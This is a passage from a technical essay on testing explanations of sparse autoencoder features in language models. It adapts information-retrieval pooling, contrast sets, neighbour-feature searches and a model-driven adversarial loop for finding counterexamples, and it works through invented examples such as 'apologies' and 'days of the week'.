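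Language models can also misjudge documents. In one benchmark, a second model's judgments differed from GPT-4.1's on 27% of the documents, yet the two resulting rankings of systems had a correlation of 0.89. Errors on single documents partly cancel when a tester ranks systems by averaging over thousands of documents, but someone can reject an explanation because of a single disputed context.

### The explanation as a query

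Paulo and colleagues treat explanations as queries and contexts as documents in their embedding score. They don't use pooling, because they select the contexts beforehand according to whether the feature is active. A proposed extension to pooling would treat the feature as a search system, since it ranks contexts by how strongly they activate it.

| Search evaluation | Feature explanations |
|---|---|
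| Query | Explanation |
| Document | Context |
| Relevant document | Covered context |
| Search system | Feature |
| Relevant document that the system fails to return | Counterexample |
| Recall of the system | Precision of the explanation |
| Precision of the system | Recall of the explanation |

Precision and recall change places because the explanation is now under test instead of the search system.

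A set of top-activating contexts is therefore a pool that a single system has filled. The feature is active on every context in the set, so the set contains no inactive context that an explanation covers. As a result, any explanation appears to have 100% precision on the set, just as system A appears to have 100% recall in the "car safety" example because the pool contains no relevant document that A missed. The random half of a top-and-random sample adds a second source, but a weak one, because random contexts rarely include a counterexample.

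Unjudged items also bias the two kinds of evaluation in opposite directions. Buckley and colleagues point out that unjudged documents can only lower a new search system's score, so a new system that still beats the old ones really is better. If testers treat unjudged inactive contexts as uncovered by an explanation, they can only overestimate its precision. Low precision is therefore believable even from a poor pool, while high precision may just mean that the testers missed the inactive contexts that the explanation covers.

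Take the explanation "the word 'stop'" for the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Adding a keyword search for "stop" to the pool exposes the error at once. In the invented corpus, 1,000 contexts contain the word and 100 of them activate the feature. Suppose the pool starts with those 100, and the search returns matching contexts in random order. On average, the pool then looks like this:

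| Contexts taken from the keyword search | Counterexamples in the pool | Precision within the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 69% |
| 200 | 180 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10% |

Fifty contexts are more than enough to refute the explanation, but precision within the pool depends on the pool's depth, and only the last row gives the true value. To estimate precision from a smaller pool, testers must weight each context according to its chance of selection.

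Testing feature explanations differs from evaluating search engines in what testers can know without judging. A program can easily run the model on the whole corpus and record the feature's activation on every context. Only coverage requires a judge, who must read the context and decide whether the explanation fits. Testers looking for counterexamples can therefore discard all active contexts and have judges read only inactive ones. They can also write a new context and measure the feature's activation on it immediately, whereas the documents in a test collection are fixed.

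TREC also differs in keeping its queries fixed, so its judgments remain valid for years. Rewriting an explanation changes the query, which may invalidate the coverage judgments but not the recorded activations. If the new explanation is strictly narrower, as when "the word 'stop'" becomes "'stop' after a negative contraction", the judge only has to reread the contexts that the old one covered, because the rest stay uncovered. A broader or different explanation needs new judgments for the whole pool.

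Cost limits how deep the pools can be. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection with Llama 3.1 70B, 1,700 judgments per explanation, the number made per query in TREC-8, would cost about 10 cents, or $100,000 for a million explanations. At the price Nelson and colleagues paid for GPT-4.1, which judged longer texts one at a time, the total would be about $1.8 million. Pools that deep are affordable for the few hundred explanations that somebody relies on, but hardly for a complete catalogue.

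### Collections built to be hard

A pool contains only what its sources return. Researchers who suspect a weakness can also build a collection to test for it. For a contrast set, they change an existing example slightly so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the system's answer changes too. In adversarial data collection with a model in the loop, people write examples, test each one on a model immediately, and keep the ones it gets wrong.

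*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) applied the idea of contrast sets to search engines. It uses 2,556 pairs of documents that are almost identical except for a negation. In one pair, both documents describe how stainless steel replaced nickel in coins, but one says this happened everywhere except in the United States and Canada, and the other says it happened there too. Paid workers wrote two queries for each pair, each answered by only one of the two documents.

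A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong. Because that would look like 50% accuracy, Weller and colleagues gave credit only if the system got both right. Random ordering scores 25% by this measure. No system that turns the query and the document into separate vectors scored above 12%, and the best of the slower systems that read both texts together reached 50.6%. Systems that scored well on ordinary benchmarks did worse than chance on this one. In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) found that language models which reorder a list of results did about 20% better than earlier approaches, but still worse than people.

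Scoring in pairs would also suit explanations. In the running example, the feature activates on "don't stop" but not on "do stop", while the explanation "the word 'stop'" matches both. This explanation is right half the time if each text counts separately, but it scores zero if it has to get both right. The pair also points to the missing condition, because the two texts differ only in the negation.

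Language models can now produce such pairs in bulk. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a model find the sentence in a document that supports a claim and rewrite only that part so that it supports the opposite claim. This produced 63,372 pairs from 116,842 combinations of claims and documents. A second language model confirmed that 78% of these pairs met all the criteria. Two people also checked 120 of them. One judged that the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim in 88% of cases, and the other in only 58%.

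Testers can measure whether an edit has switched a feature off, so they need a judge only to decide whether the explanation covers the edited text.

### What hard collections measure

Critics object that such collections reflect the people who built them, and the model they were trying to defeat, more than the task. In early trials for *NevIR*, for example, workers copied words that appeared in only one of the two documents, which made the queries easy to match. Weller and colleagues prohibited this, which removed the clue that TF-IDF, a classic word-matching method, uses. As a result, TF-IDF scored 2%, far below random ordering.

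Abrishamchian and colleagues used existing queries without such a rule, and word matching did best. BM25, a close relative of TF-IDF, scored the original document above the edited one in 84% of the pairs with the smallest edits. Two vector-based systems did so in 58% and 56%, close to chance. The two studies measure different things, and BM25 may have scored the original higher only because an edit removed a word that was in the query. Still, word matching appears to fail on one negation test and do comparatively well on the other.

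Improvement on one hard collection may also fail to carry over to another. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained systems on *NevIR* and on a collection of queries that exclude something, such as a search for flowers other than tulips. Training on one did not reliably improve results on the other, and only the systems that read the query and document together could generalise between the two.

Training only on contrasting pairs of documents can make a system worse at ordinary search. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed the *NevIR* pairs among other search results and trained a ranking program on the pairs alone. The share of queries for which it ranked the right document in the pair higher rose from 52% to 57%, but that document's average position in the full list fell from 4th to 92nd. Similarly, revising an explanation only to avoid known counterexamples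 may make it too narrow.

The objection applies much more strongly to error rates than to individual errors. If a feature stays inactive on "didn't stop", the explanation "'stop' after a negative contraction" is wrong, however the tester found the example. But the share of failures in a collection of hard examples depends on how much effort its builders put into finding them, so it doesn't measure precision on ordinary text. Testers should report it as the success rate of a particular search.

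Researchers in language processing often collect examples that defeat one model and then use them to evaluate others, which is unfair to the model they attacked. This part of the objection doesn't apply when a tester is studying one particular feature, because every activation comes from that feature. The same unfairness arises, however, when testers compare two explanations of a feature and an adversary has attacked only one of them. The collection is then full of that explanation's errors, so the other looks better than it is.

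### Rules for testing explanations

Testers should fill the pool from sources that work in different ways. In the 2005 news collection, 49 runs missed hundreds of relevant documents that one unusual run found. At TREC-8, people searching by hand found over a thousand relevant documents that no automatic system had contributed. Even simple systems can help. The *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024), which covers search across languages, reports that adding 71 baseline runs made the collection more stable.

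Texts for testing an explanation could come from a keyword search, a search by meaning, contexts that activate similar features, and a person or language model writing texts to fit the explanation. A keyword search alone would repeat the mistake of relying on title words. For the explanation "requests to end an activity", a search for "stop" would miss every counterexample that uses only other words, such as "halt".

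Whenever a new source or a competing explanation arrives, testers should judge what it adds. TREC did this under time pressure in 2020, when it built a collection of research on COVID-19. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes five rounds between April and July, during which the literature grew from 51,103 to 191,175 articles and the number of judgments from 8,691 to 69,318. To compare two explanations of a feature, testers should search for counterexamples to both with the same effort, merge the results, and judge both explanations on every context in the merged pool. If they can't do all of this, they should mark the missing judgments as unknown and count them. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) uses such a count as a proxy for a collection's reusability, which is higher when fewer of a new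 system's documents are unjudged.

A report on an explanation should state the size of the corpus and the depth of the pool, meaning how many contexts each source contributed. "No counterexamples found" is weak evidence if the tester read 20 contexts and much stronger evidence if the tester read 500 from four sources. Depth matters most when there are few sources. *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (2020) recommends deeper pools when few groups contribute. In its simulations with three groups, a fifth of the original number, the pool had to reach depth 80 to rank systems as accurately as a pool from more groups. Corpus size matters because of the crowding that Buckley and colleagues found. If a word search returns ten times as many matches in a larger corpus, the top 50 may all be of the same common kind.

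Testers can also repeat Zobel's test on their sources of counterexamples by removing the counterexamples that only one source found and counting how many remain. If removing the texts written by a language model eliminates most of the counterexamples, the other sources were too weak, and a further source might well find more. Testers should remove closely related sources together, as is done with search systems. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) removes all of a team's runs at once because they vary so little, and two prompts for the same language model are probably just as similar. If the count hardly changes whichever source is removed, the sources found mostly the same counterexamples, but they may also have all missed the same ones, as the search systems missed the same relevant pages among TREC's 25 million web pages.

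## Finding counterexamples in existing text

A large collection of text probably contains counterexamples to most over-broad explanations, so a tester can look for them there before writing new texts. Most evaluations skip this search. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies how the settings of a scoring pipeline affect the scores, but for detection it still uses ten randomly chosen inactive sentences per feature.

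The search takes four steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE over the corpus and store the activations. The SAE computes all its features at once, so a single pass serves every explanation. Storing only the non-zero activations keeps the files small. With 64 active features per token, 10 million tokens produce 640 million entries, or about 5 gigabytes at eight bytes each.
2. Cut the corpus into contexts and remove those that activate the feature under test. Ten million tokens make 312,500 contexts of 32 tokens, and a typical feature is inactive on almost all of them.
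3. Rank the inactive contexts by how likely the explanation is to cover them, using several different methods.
4. Merge the top of each ranking into one pool, remove duplicates, and have the judge decide which contexts the explanation covers. Each covered context is a counterexample.

The tester should also record which ranking supplied each context and at what position, because the weights for estimating precision depend on both.

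Some rankings are based on the wording of the explanation, so the tester has to repeat them after every rewrite. Others are based on the feature's activations and return the same contexts regardless of the explanation, so the tester can reuse them. With these, however, the judge will spend more time on contexts that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Searching from the explanation

Keyword search works well for explanations that name particular words. For the explanation "'stop' after a negative contraction", searching the invented corpus for "n't stop" returns the 100 active contexts and all 50 counterexamples, so the judge has almost nothing to decide.

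Explanations about meaning need a list of search terms, and the search finds only text that contains one of them. A model could write the list, as GPT-3.5 did for Huang and colleagues' audit. This would work well for "color-related words", since most mentions of a colour use a colour word, but badly for "sarcastic praise", because sarcasm has no distinctive vocabulary. Very common terms can return thousands of matches, and the tester then has to draw a random sample from them.

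An embedding model can find contexts that express the explanation in other words. The tester ranks each inactive context $c$ by how close its vector $e(c)$ is to the explanation's vector $e(E)$:

$$s(c) = \cos\big(e(E),\, e(c)\big).$$

In 2024, EleutherAI suggested embedding explanations to generate counterexamples, but left this for future work. The resulting ranking of texts is likely to be rough, because the embedding score of Paulo and colleagues uses the same comparison and agreed only weakly with human ratings. This does less harm in a search than in a score, because the ranking only determines which texts the judge reads.

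This ranking works best when the explanation names a topic. An explanation such as "'stop' after a negative contraction" describes texts without resembling them, and its vector may well lie closer to a page about English grammar than to "the rain didn't stop". The tester can avoid this by searching with a few sentences that fit the explanation instead of the explanation itself. It is harder to avoid the problem that a single vector represents the whole context, which blurs small differences such as the negations in *NevIR*.

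### Searching from the activating contexts

Delphi, EleutherAI's library for explaining and scoring features, includes a search that does not use the explanation. According to its documentation, Delphi embeds the activating and inactive contexts, builds an index for fast similarity search, and returns the inactive contexts most similar to the activating ones. It can save the embeddings for later runs.

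Such a search returns texts that share a subject or style with the activating contexts but lack what the feature requires. Suppose a feature activates on weekdays in timetables. The search will return timetable entries without a weekday, which are counterexamples if the explanation is "timetables". But if the explanation is "days of the week", the counterexamples are weekdays in novels, diaries and news reports, which don't resemble timetables. The more an explanation overgeneralizes, the less its counterexamples can resemble the activating texts, so ranking by similarity may miss the worst errors.

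In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) introduced a strategy for choosing negative sentences by similarity. They argued that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and don't allow for polysemanticity, where one feature responds to several unrelated things. They therefore tested explanations on "close negative sentences", which falsify them more effectively, and found that this evaluation exposed biases in existing interpretability methods. In a later paper, Jordan McCann credits them with formalising the bias of detection towards recall.

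They also divided each explanation into structured components and had their explainer refine it repeatedly in a tree-based procedure. Both changes improved the quality of the explanations. They used their methods to study how the complexity and polysemanticity of features change across a model's layers.

### Features that share an explanation

Other features are a promising source of counterexamples because many features share an explanation. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), McCann analysed expert-written labels for 722 features of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other feature, and 40% with at least nine others. Identifying one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information, and a label provides 6.65 bits on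 average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

Suppose features $f$ and $g$ have the same explanation, and it covers every context that activates either of them. Any context that activates only $g$ is then a counterexample to the explanation of $f$. If $A_f$ and $A_g$ are the sets of contexts that activate the two features, the precision of the explanation for $f$ is at most

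$$\frac{|A_f|}{|A_f \cup A_g|} .$$

For two equally common features that are never active on the same context, the limit is 50%. For ten such features it is 10%.

In McCann's data, the experts' notes on some of the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" add conditions, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". If a feature activates only on plural nouns in algebra, plural nouns in a cookery book are counterexamples to its label. The same label may still be right for several features, because the 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and features in different layers can activate on the same texts. Features that share a label are therefore worth checking, but they provide counterexamples only where their activations differ.

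These labels also average only three words. McCann expects machine-written explanations to repeat at least as often but didn't measure how often they do. Longer explanations may be less likely to match word for word, even when they make nearly the same claim.

Testers can find related features by comparing decoder directions instead of labels. In 2024, EleutherAI looked for a feature's neighbours, meaning features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to its own. It did this because of feature splitting, in which a concept that has a single feature in a small SAE is divided among several narrower features in a larger one. For each neighbour, the tester can simply look up contexts in the stored activations where the neighbour is active and the tested feature is not. EleutherAI put its results in an appendix because its method didn't fully account for features that are active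 together.

Neighbours are especially useful in cases of absorption, where a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. Tian and colleagues describe a mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra because algebra has its own feature. Contexts that activate the algebra feature are counterexamples to the explanation "mathematics".

McCann proposes choosing neighbours by how often they activate on the same texts as $f$, measured by the Jaccard similarity

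$$J(f,g) = \frac{|A_f \cap A_g|}{|A_f \cup A_g|} .$$

For each neighbour $g$, the tester draws pairs of texts in which one text activates only $f$ and the other activates only $g$. A judge rates how well the explanation fits each text, and the discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates $f$ gets the higher rating. A score of 0.5 means the explanation doesn't distinguish the feature from its neighbours. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge reads 64 texts, fewer than the 200 that Paulo and colleagues use for detection.

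McCann didn't test this score. The method also won't select two features as neighbours if they divide a concept so cleanly that they never activate on the same text, because their Jaccard similarity is zero. These pairs would provide the most useful texts, since every text that activates one feature is a potential counterexample for the other. Comparing decoder directions could still find them.

Delisle and Tan (2026) compared random inactive contexts with contexts from decoder neighbours in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE on each of eight language models and drew 100 active features at random from each SAE. One language model explained each feature, and another used the explanation to predict whether the feature was active on a context. Qwen and Mistral took turns as explainer and scorer. The scorer had to separate up to 50 active contexts from 50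 random inactive ones, and then from up to 50 inactive contexts on which a neighbour was active. The table gives the mean AUC.

| Model studied | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: neighbours | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
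| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Every score fell, by 0.12 on average when Qwen wrote the explanations and by 0.08 when Mistral did. These drops covered 30 to 40% of the distance between the original scores and 0.5, the score expected from guessing. With random contexts, the explanations for Gemma-2-9B scored clearly higher than those for GPT-2, but with neighbours the two sets of scores were practically equal, whichever model wrote the explanations.

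The lower scores don't show how many neighbour contexts the explanations covered. Some explanations were presumably too broad, but a scorer can also fail to apply a correct explanation when the difference between contexts is subtle. To separate these causes, a judge would have to check the contexts that the scorer wrongly accepted.

The choice of inactive contexts can change whether a new method appears to help. Delisle and Tan propose training SAEs after removing one direction that dominates the activations of many models. They tested this on the 100 features with the largest effect on each model's predictions. For GPT-2, with Mistral writing the explanations, removing the direction raised the score from 0.665 to 0.715 on random contexts but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.619 on neighbours. The same reversal occurred for Qwen-2.5-7B. When Qwen wrote the explanations, however, both scores improved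 for both models, so the reversal also depends on the explainer and scorer.

### Near misses

A near miss is a context that almost activates the feature. Many SAEs compute a value for each feature and set it to zero unless it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $w$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b$ a constant and $h_t$ the model's activation vector at token $t$, the highest value in context $c$ is

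$$a(c) = \max_t \,(w \cdot h_t + b),$$

and the feature is active if $a(c) > \tau$. The tester ranks the inactive contexts by $a(c)$, highest first. The usual stored activations aren't enough for this, because the SAE has already replaced every value below the threshold with zero. The tester has to save the original values for the features under test.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) included near misses when they tested descriptions of 512 features of Qwen3.6-27B in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. Their paper is mainly about a language model that writes texts to activate a given direction, and the test compared descriptions based on those texts with descriptions based on a corpus. For each feature, the scorer read 20 active contexts, ten contexts with no activation and ten near misses. Any context with a peak below the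 threshold could count as a near miss, so some may have peaked well below it.

Descriptions based on the corpus matched 71% of the active contexts, and the scorer rejected 91% of the inactive ones. Descriptions based on the generated texts were much narrower. They matched 38% of the active contexts, and the scorer rejected 99% of the inactive ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that the inactive contexts were easy for every kind of description.

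The 91% combines near misses with contexts that had no activation. Even if every wrongly accepted context was a near miss, the corpus-based descriptions would have matched only about 18% of the near misses. Many of those matches may have little to do with the feature, since the feature's own description matched 9% of the inactive contexts and descriptions of unrelated features matched 6% of the same contexts. Near misses therefore produced few counterexamples in this test.

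One likely reason is that the ranking does not depend on the explanation. A feature may be active on "don't stop" but have a value far below the threshold on "didn't stop". The second phrase then ranks low, even though the explanation "'stop' after a negative contraction" covers it. A near miss is also easier to dispute than a clear failure like this one, because a slightly lower threshold would make the feature active on it. Near misses are more useful for examining where a feature's activation begins, particularly when an explanation states a precise boundary.

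### Three rankings of one explanation

Suppose a feature activates only on apologies for being late, such as "Sorry I'm late, the bus broke down", but its explanation is "apologies". A neighbouring feature activates on mentions of mistakes. The table shows the top three inactive contexts from each of three rankings. Both features and all the texts are invented.

| Ranking | Invented context | Covered by "apologies"? |
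|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the explanation | "How to write a sincere apology in five steps" | Disputable |
| | "We apologise for the error in your bill." | Yes, a counterexample |
| | "Please forgive me for what I said last night." | Yes, a counterexample |
| Similarity to activating contexts | "The bus broke down, so I walked." | No |
| | "Sorry about the mess, the sink broke." | Yes, a counterexample |
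| | "Thanks for your quick reply." | No |
| Neighbour active | "Excuse my mistake, the total should be 40." | Yes, a counterexample |
| | "We apologise for the error in your bill." | Yes, found twice |
| | "The report contains several errors." | No |

The pool has eight different contexts, four of them counterexamples. Each ranking found one that the other two missed. A keyword search for "sorry" and "apologise" would have found only two of the four, because the others ask for forgiveness in different words. The title about writing an apology mentions apologies without making one, so the judge needs to know whether the explanation covers such mentions.

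The four counterexamples are apologies for an error in a bill, hurtful words, a mess and a wrong total. Comparing them with the activating contexts suggests that lateness is the missing condition. The tester could check this by looking for apologies that differ from an activating context only in their reason, but the corpus may not contain any.

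## Having a language model write counterexamples

A language model can write texts that a corpus lacks. For the feature that activates on "Sorry I'm late, the bus broke down" and has the explanation "apologies", a model could write "Sorry I'm muddy, the bus broke down", and the tester could measure the feature's activation on that sentence straight away. The idea dates to 2023, when OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanations of neurons and used the resulting activations to revise the explanations. Most later tests have the model write texts that should activate the feature, which is an easier task.

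### Counting the texts that activate the feature

EleutherAI's 2024 test with ten written texts per explanation used generation scoring, in which the score is the number of texts that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2023 and early 2024. EleutherAI suggested that many scores were low either because the explanations left out context needed to activate the feature or because the writing model was too weak.

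It also warned that the texts may miss some of the settings in which a feature activates. Texts that are too similar can also completely hide an explanation's lack of precision. If a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it gets a perfect score if the writer happens to put "stop" after "don't" in all ten texts.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison group. For each explanation, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. Each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The explanation passes this input test if the first five sentences score higher on average than the neutral ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the test to about 12,000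 features and neurons from four models.

Passing takes very little. Neutral sentences usually leave an SAE feature at zero, so a single activating sentence out of five is enough. If each sentence activates the feature with probability $p$, the explanation passes with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^5 ,$$

which is 67% for $p = 0.2$ and 97% for $p = 0.5$. An explanation can therefore fail on four sentences out of five and still pass more often than not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail result may oversimplify a feature's behaviour. They also suspect that the test favours long descriptions, which give the writer more chances to include an activating token.

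The pass rates for neurons and SAE features aren't comparable either. Explanations based on activating texts passed for 86% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, but for only about 57% of one group of SAE features in Gemma-2 2B. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so one of the two averages is almost always higher, and even an unrelated explanation would pass about half the time. When an explanation is unrelated to an SAE feature, both averages are usually zero, so the explanation fails.

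*SAEExplainer* reports both kinds of score for Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o mini wrote. It covers two layers in each of three models.

| Model and layer | Written texts that reached the activation threshold | Explanations that passed the input test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, first layer tested | 21% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B, second layer tested | 28% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first layer tested | 34% | 49% |
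| Llama-3.1-8B, second layer tested | 28% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-27B, first layer tested | 38% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-27B, second layer tested | 16% | 38% |

In every row, most of the written texts fell short of the threshold. Explanations by GPT-5 did better, but at most 54% of their texts reached it. The writer may have caused some of these failures, but many explanations seem to fail even on texts meant to confirm them, so refuting those explanations doesn't require adversarial texts.

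### Why confirming texts overstate precision

An adversary is useful for the explanations that pass. A language model asked for an example of a category tends to give a typical one, and the usual prompts encourage this. The prompt in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) requires a sentence that "exemplifies all the key terms and structures" in the description. It also requires each sentence to differ from the previous ones, but doesn't specify how. For "days of the week", a writer could satisfy the prompt with "The meeting is on Monday at nine" followed by "The meeting is on Tuesday at ten".

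The explainer has usually seen only strongly activating texts, and these may well be typical examples too. The writer then produces more texts like the ones the explanation was based on. The neutral sentences don't help, because the prompt asks for sentences on a completely unrelated topic.

An invented case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a feature activates on 95% of the typical texts that its explanation covers and on 10% of the unusual ones. If 60% of the covered contexts in a corpus are typical, the precision is

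$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61 .$$

If 90% of the written texts are typical, the same calculation gives 0.865.

Model-written texts can also make precision look too low. A single sentence may lack context that the feature needs, or may not fit the explanation. A model that lists members of a category can give rare ones too much weight, as in Huang and colleagues' audit of neurons. A generation score can therefore be higher or lower than the true precision. But when an explanation scores nine out of ten, the most likely problem is that the texts were too easy.

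### An adversarial writing loop

An adversary looks for a text that the explanation clearly covers and on which the feature is inactive. For an explanation $E$, the task is to find a text $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \; J(E, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(x) \le \theta \quad \text{and} \quad N(x) \ge \nu .$$

Here $J(E,x)$ is the judge's confidence that the explanation $E$ covers the text $x$, $a(x)$ is the feature's highest activation on any token, and $\theta$ is the highest activation at which the feature still counts as inactive. For an SAE feature, $\theta$ can be zero. $N(x)$ measures how natural the text is, for example by the average probability that a language model assigns to its tokens, and $\nu$ is the lowest acceptable value of $N(x)$.

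The search maximises the judge's confidence because coverage is harder to achieve than low activation, since almost any sentence leaves a given feature inactive. The naturalness condition excludes odd strings that nobody would write. Without it, the search could exploit the SAE's fragility. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that tiny changes to an input can alter which features are active.

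The following loop searches for such texts. It is a proposal that combines steps from several papers.

1. **Propose.** Give the writer the explanation and a few activating texts. Ask for ten texts that the explanation covers but that differ from the activating ones as much as possible, including cases at the edge of the category.
2. **Measure.** Run the texts through the model and its SAE, and record the feature's highest activation on each.
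3. **Judge.** Pass the inactive texts to a separate judge that sees only the explanation and the text. A text becomes a counterexample if the judge's confidence exceeds a limit set in advance.
4. **Report back.** Show the writer every text with its activation. Ask what the inactive texts have in common, and request new texts that test the answer.
5. **Keep a varied set.** Add a counterexample only if it differs enough from those already in the set, for instance in its embedding or in the kind of change that produced it. Otherwise the writer can repeat one success fifty times.
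6. **Stop** after a fixed number of texts, or when several rounds have added nothing new.

The tester should also save the texts that activated the feature, because they show how many attempts each counterexample took.

*SAGE* already reports results back to the program, which can write a different text to find out why one failed to activate the feature as expected. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar stopping rule in a system that revises explanations. The system scores each explanation on 24 written texts, some of them edge cases or adversarial, and stops when the best explanation is stable and new texts reveal no further counterexamples. However, its detection test uses only five active and five inactive texts, so finding no new counterexamples is weak evidence that none remain.

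The writer needs to see the explanation throughout, because texts written from activating examples alone test only how consistent the feature is.

### Ways to vary a text

The table lists five kinds of change for the explanation "apologies", whose feature activates only on apologies for being late.

| Change | Invented text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Rare member of the category | "Mea culpa, I deleted the file." | Does the feature miss unusual forms of apology? |
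| Paraphrase | "I was wrong to say that, and I regret it." | Does it depend on words such as "sorry"? |
| Different register | "soz about the mess lol" | Does it depend on standard spelling or polite style? |
| Different language | "Entschuldigung für den Fehler in der Rechnung." | Is it limited to English? |
| Minimal edit of an activating text | "Sorry I'm muddy, the bus broke down." | Is lateness necessary? |

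The feature is inactive on all five texts, so each one refutes the explanation, but only the last one shows why. The text about the mess is both informal and unrelated to lateness, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the feature ignores informal English. Testing "soz im late lol", which is informal and about lateness, would show whether it does.

*LIME-LLM* (2026), which explains the predictions of text classifiers, also points out that a free paraphrase often changes syntax, vocabulary and tone at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the result. It therefore fixes in advance which words may change and has a language model fill in only those, producing one text per hypothesis. EleutherAI suggested two edits of this kind for features but left them for future work. One replaces the activating tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, and the other has a language model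 rewrite the words around them.

Minimal edits stay close to the activating texts, so they can miss the worst errors, just as a search by similarity can. Using rare members of the described category or changing the register produces texts that differ more. A sensible order is to start with large changes to find where the explanation fails, then use small ones to find out why.

### "Days of the week" in two rounds

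Suppose a feature has the explanation "days of the week", and its activating texts come from timetables and appointment lists. The writer produces seven texts in the first round. A text is a counterexample if the feature's activation on it is zero and the judge's confidence is at least 0.8. All the texts and numbers are invented.

| First round | Activation | Judge's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
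| "Mon to Fri 6:15 to 22:40, no service on Sunday" | 8.2 | not needed | Active |
| "weds 2pm dentist, dont forget" | 6.4 | not needed | Active |
| "La réunion est mercredi à 9 h." | 5.1 | not needed | Active |
| "She was born on a Thursday." | 0 | 0.97 | Counterexample |
| "I have always hated Mondays." | 0 | 0.96 | Counterexample |
| "Shrove Tuesday is a day for pancakes." | 0 | 0.88 | Counterexample |
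| "We leave the day after tomorrow." | 0 | 0.10 | Not covered |

The feature activates on an informal note and on a French sentence, so neither standard spelling nor English is necessary. The three active texts all contain a clock time and the three counterexamples don't, which suggests that a clock time is necessary. But the active texts also all describe a schedule or an appointment. In the second round, the writer distinguishes between these two possibilities.

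| Second round | Purpose | Activation | Judge's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mon to Fri, no service on Sunday" | Timetable without a clock time | 7.6 | not needed | Active |
| "The shop is closed on Sundays." | Schedule in an ordinary sentence | 6.9 | not needed | Active |
| "She was born on a Thursday at 6:15." | Clock time added to a counterexample | 0 | 0.97 | Counterexample |
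| "On Friday at 9:00 the storm reached the coast." | Past event with a clock time | 0 | 0.95 | Counterexample |
| "The storm will reach the coast on Friday at 9:00." | Future event with a clock time | 0 | 0.95 | Counterexample |

A clock time is neither necessary nor sufficient for the feature to activate, and a future event isn't sufficient either. The results fit a feature that activates on mentions of weekdays in schedules and appointments.

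The two rounds produced six counterexamples from 12 texts. The varied set might keep only five, because the two sentences about a birth on a Thursday are nearly identical. A cooperative writer could have written ten sentences about meetings on Monday at nine and given the same explanation a perfect score.

### Features for reasoning

Researchers have used a similar loop to test a much bigger claim, that some SAE features represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these features by picking the ones whose activations differ most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. Some also test what the features do. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, report that amplifying their reasoning features improved results on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the model's reasoning 20.5% longer.

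Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, the preprint of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to refute such claims. They require a genuine reasoning feature to do three things:

- activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text
- stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical phrases such as "therefore"
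- remain active when somebody rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

For the explanation "reasoning", a piece of reasoning that leaves the feature inactive is a counterexample. Ma and colleagues call it a false negative.

They tested 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset, and took the 100 features with the largest contrast from each. They then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into 64-token excerpts of ordinary text, for example three single tokens at the start. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the configuration.

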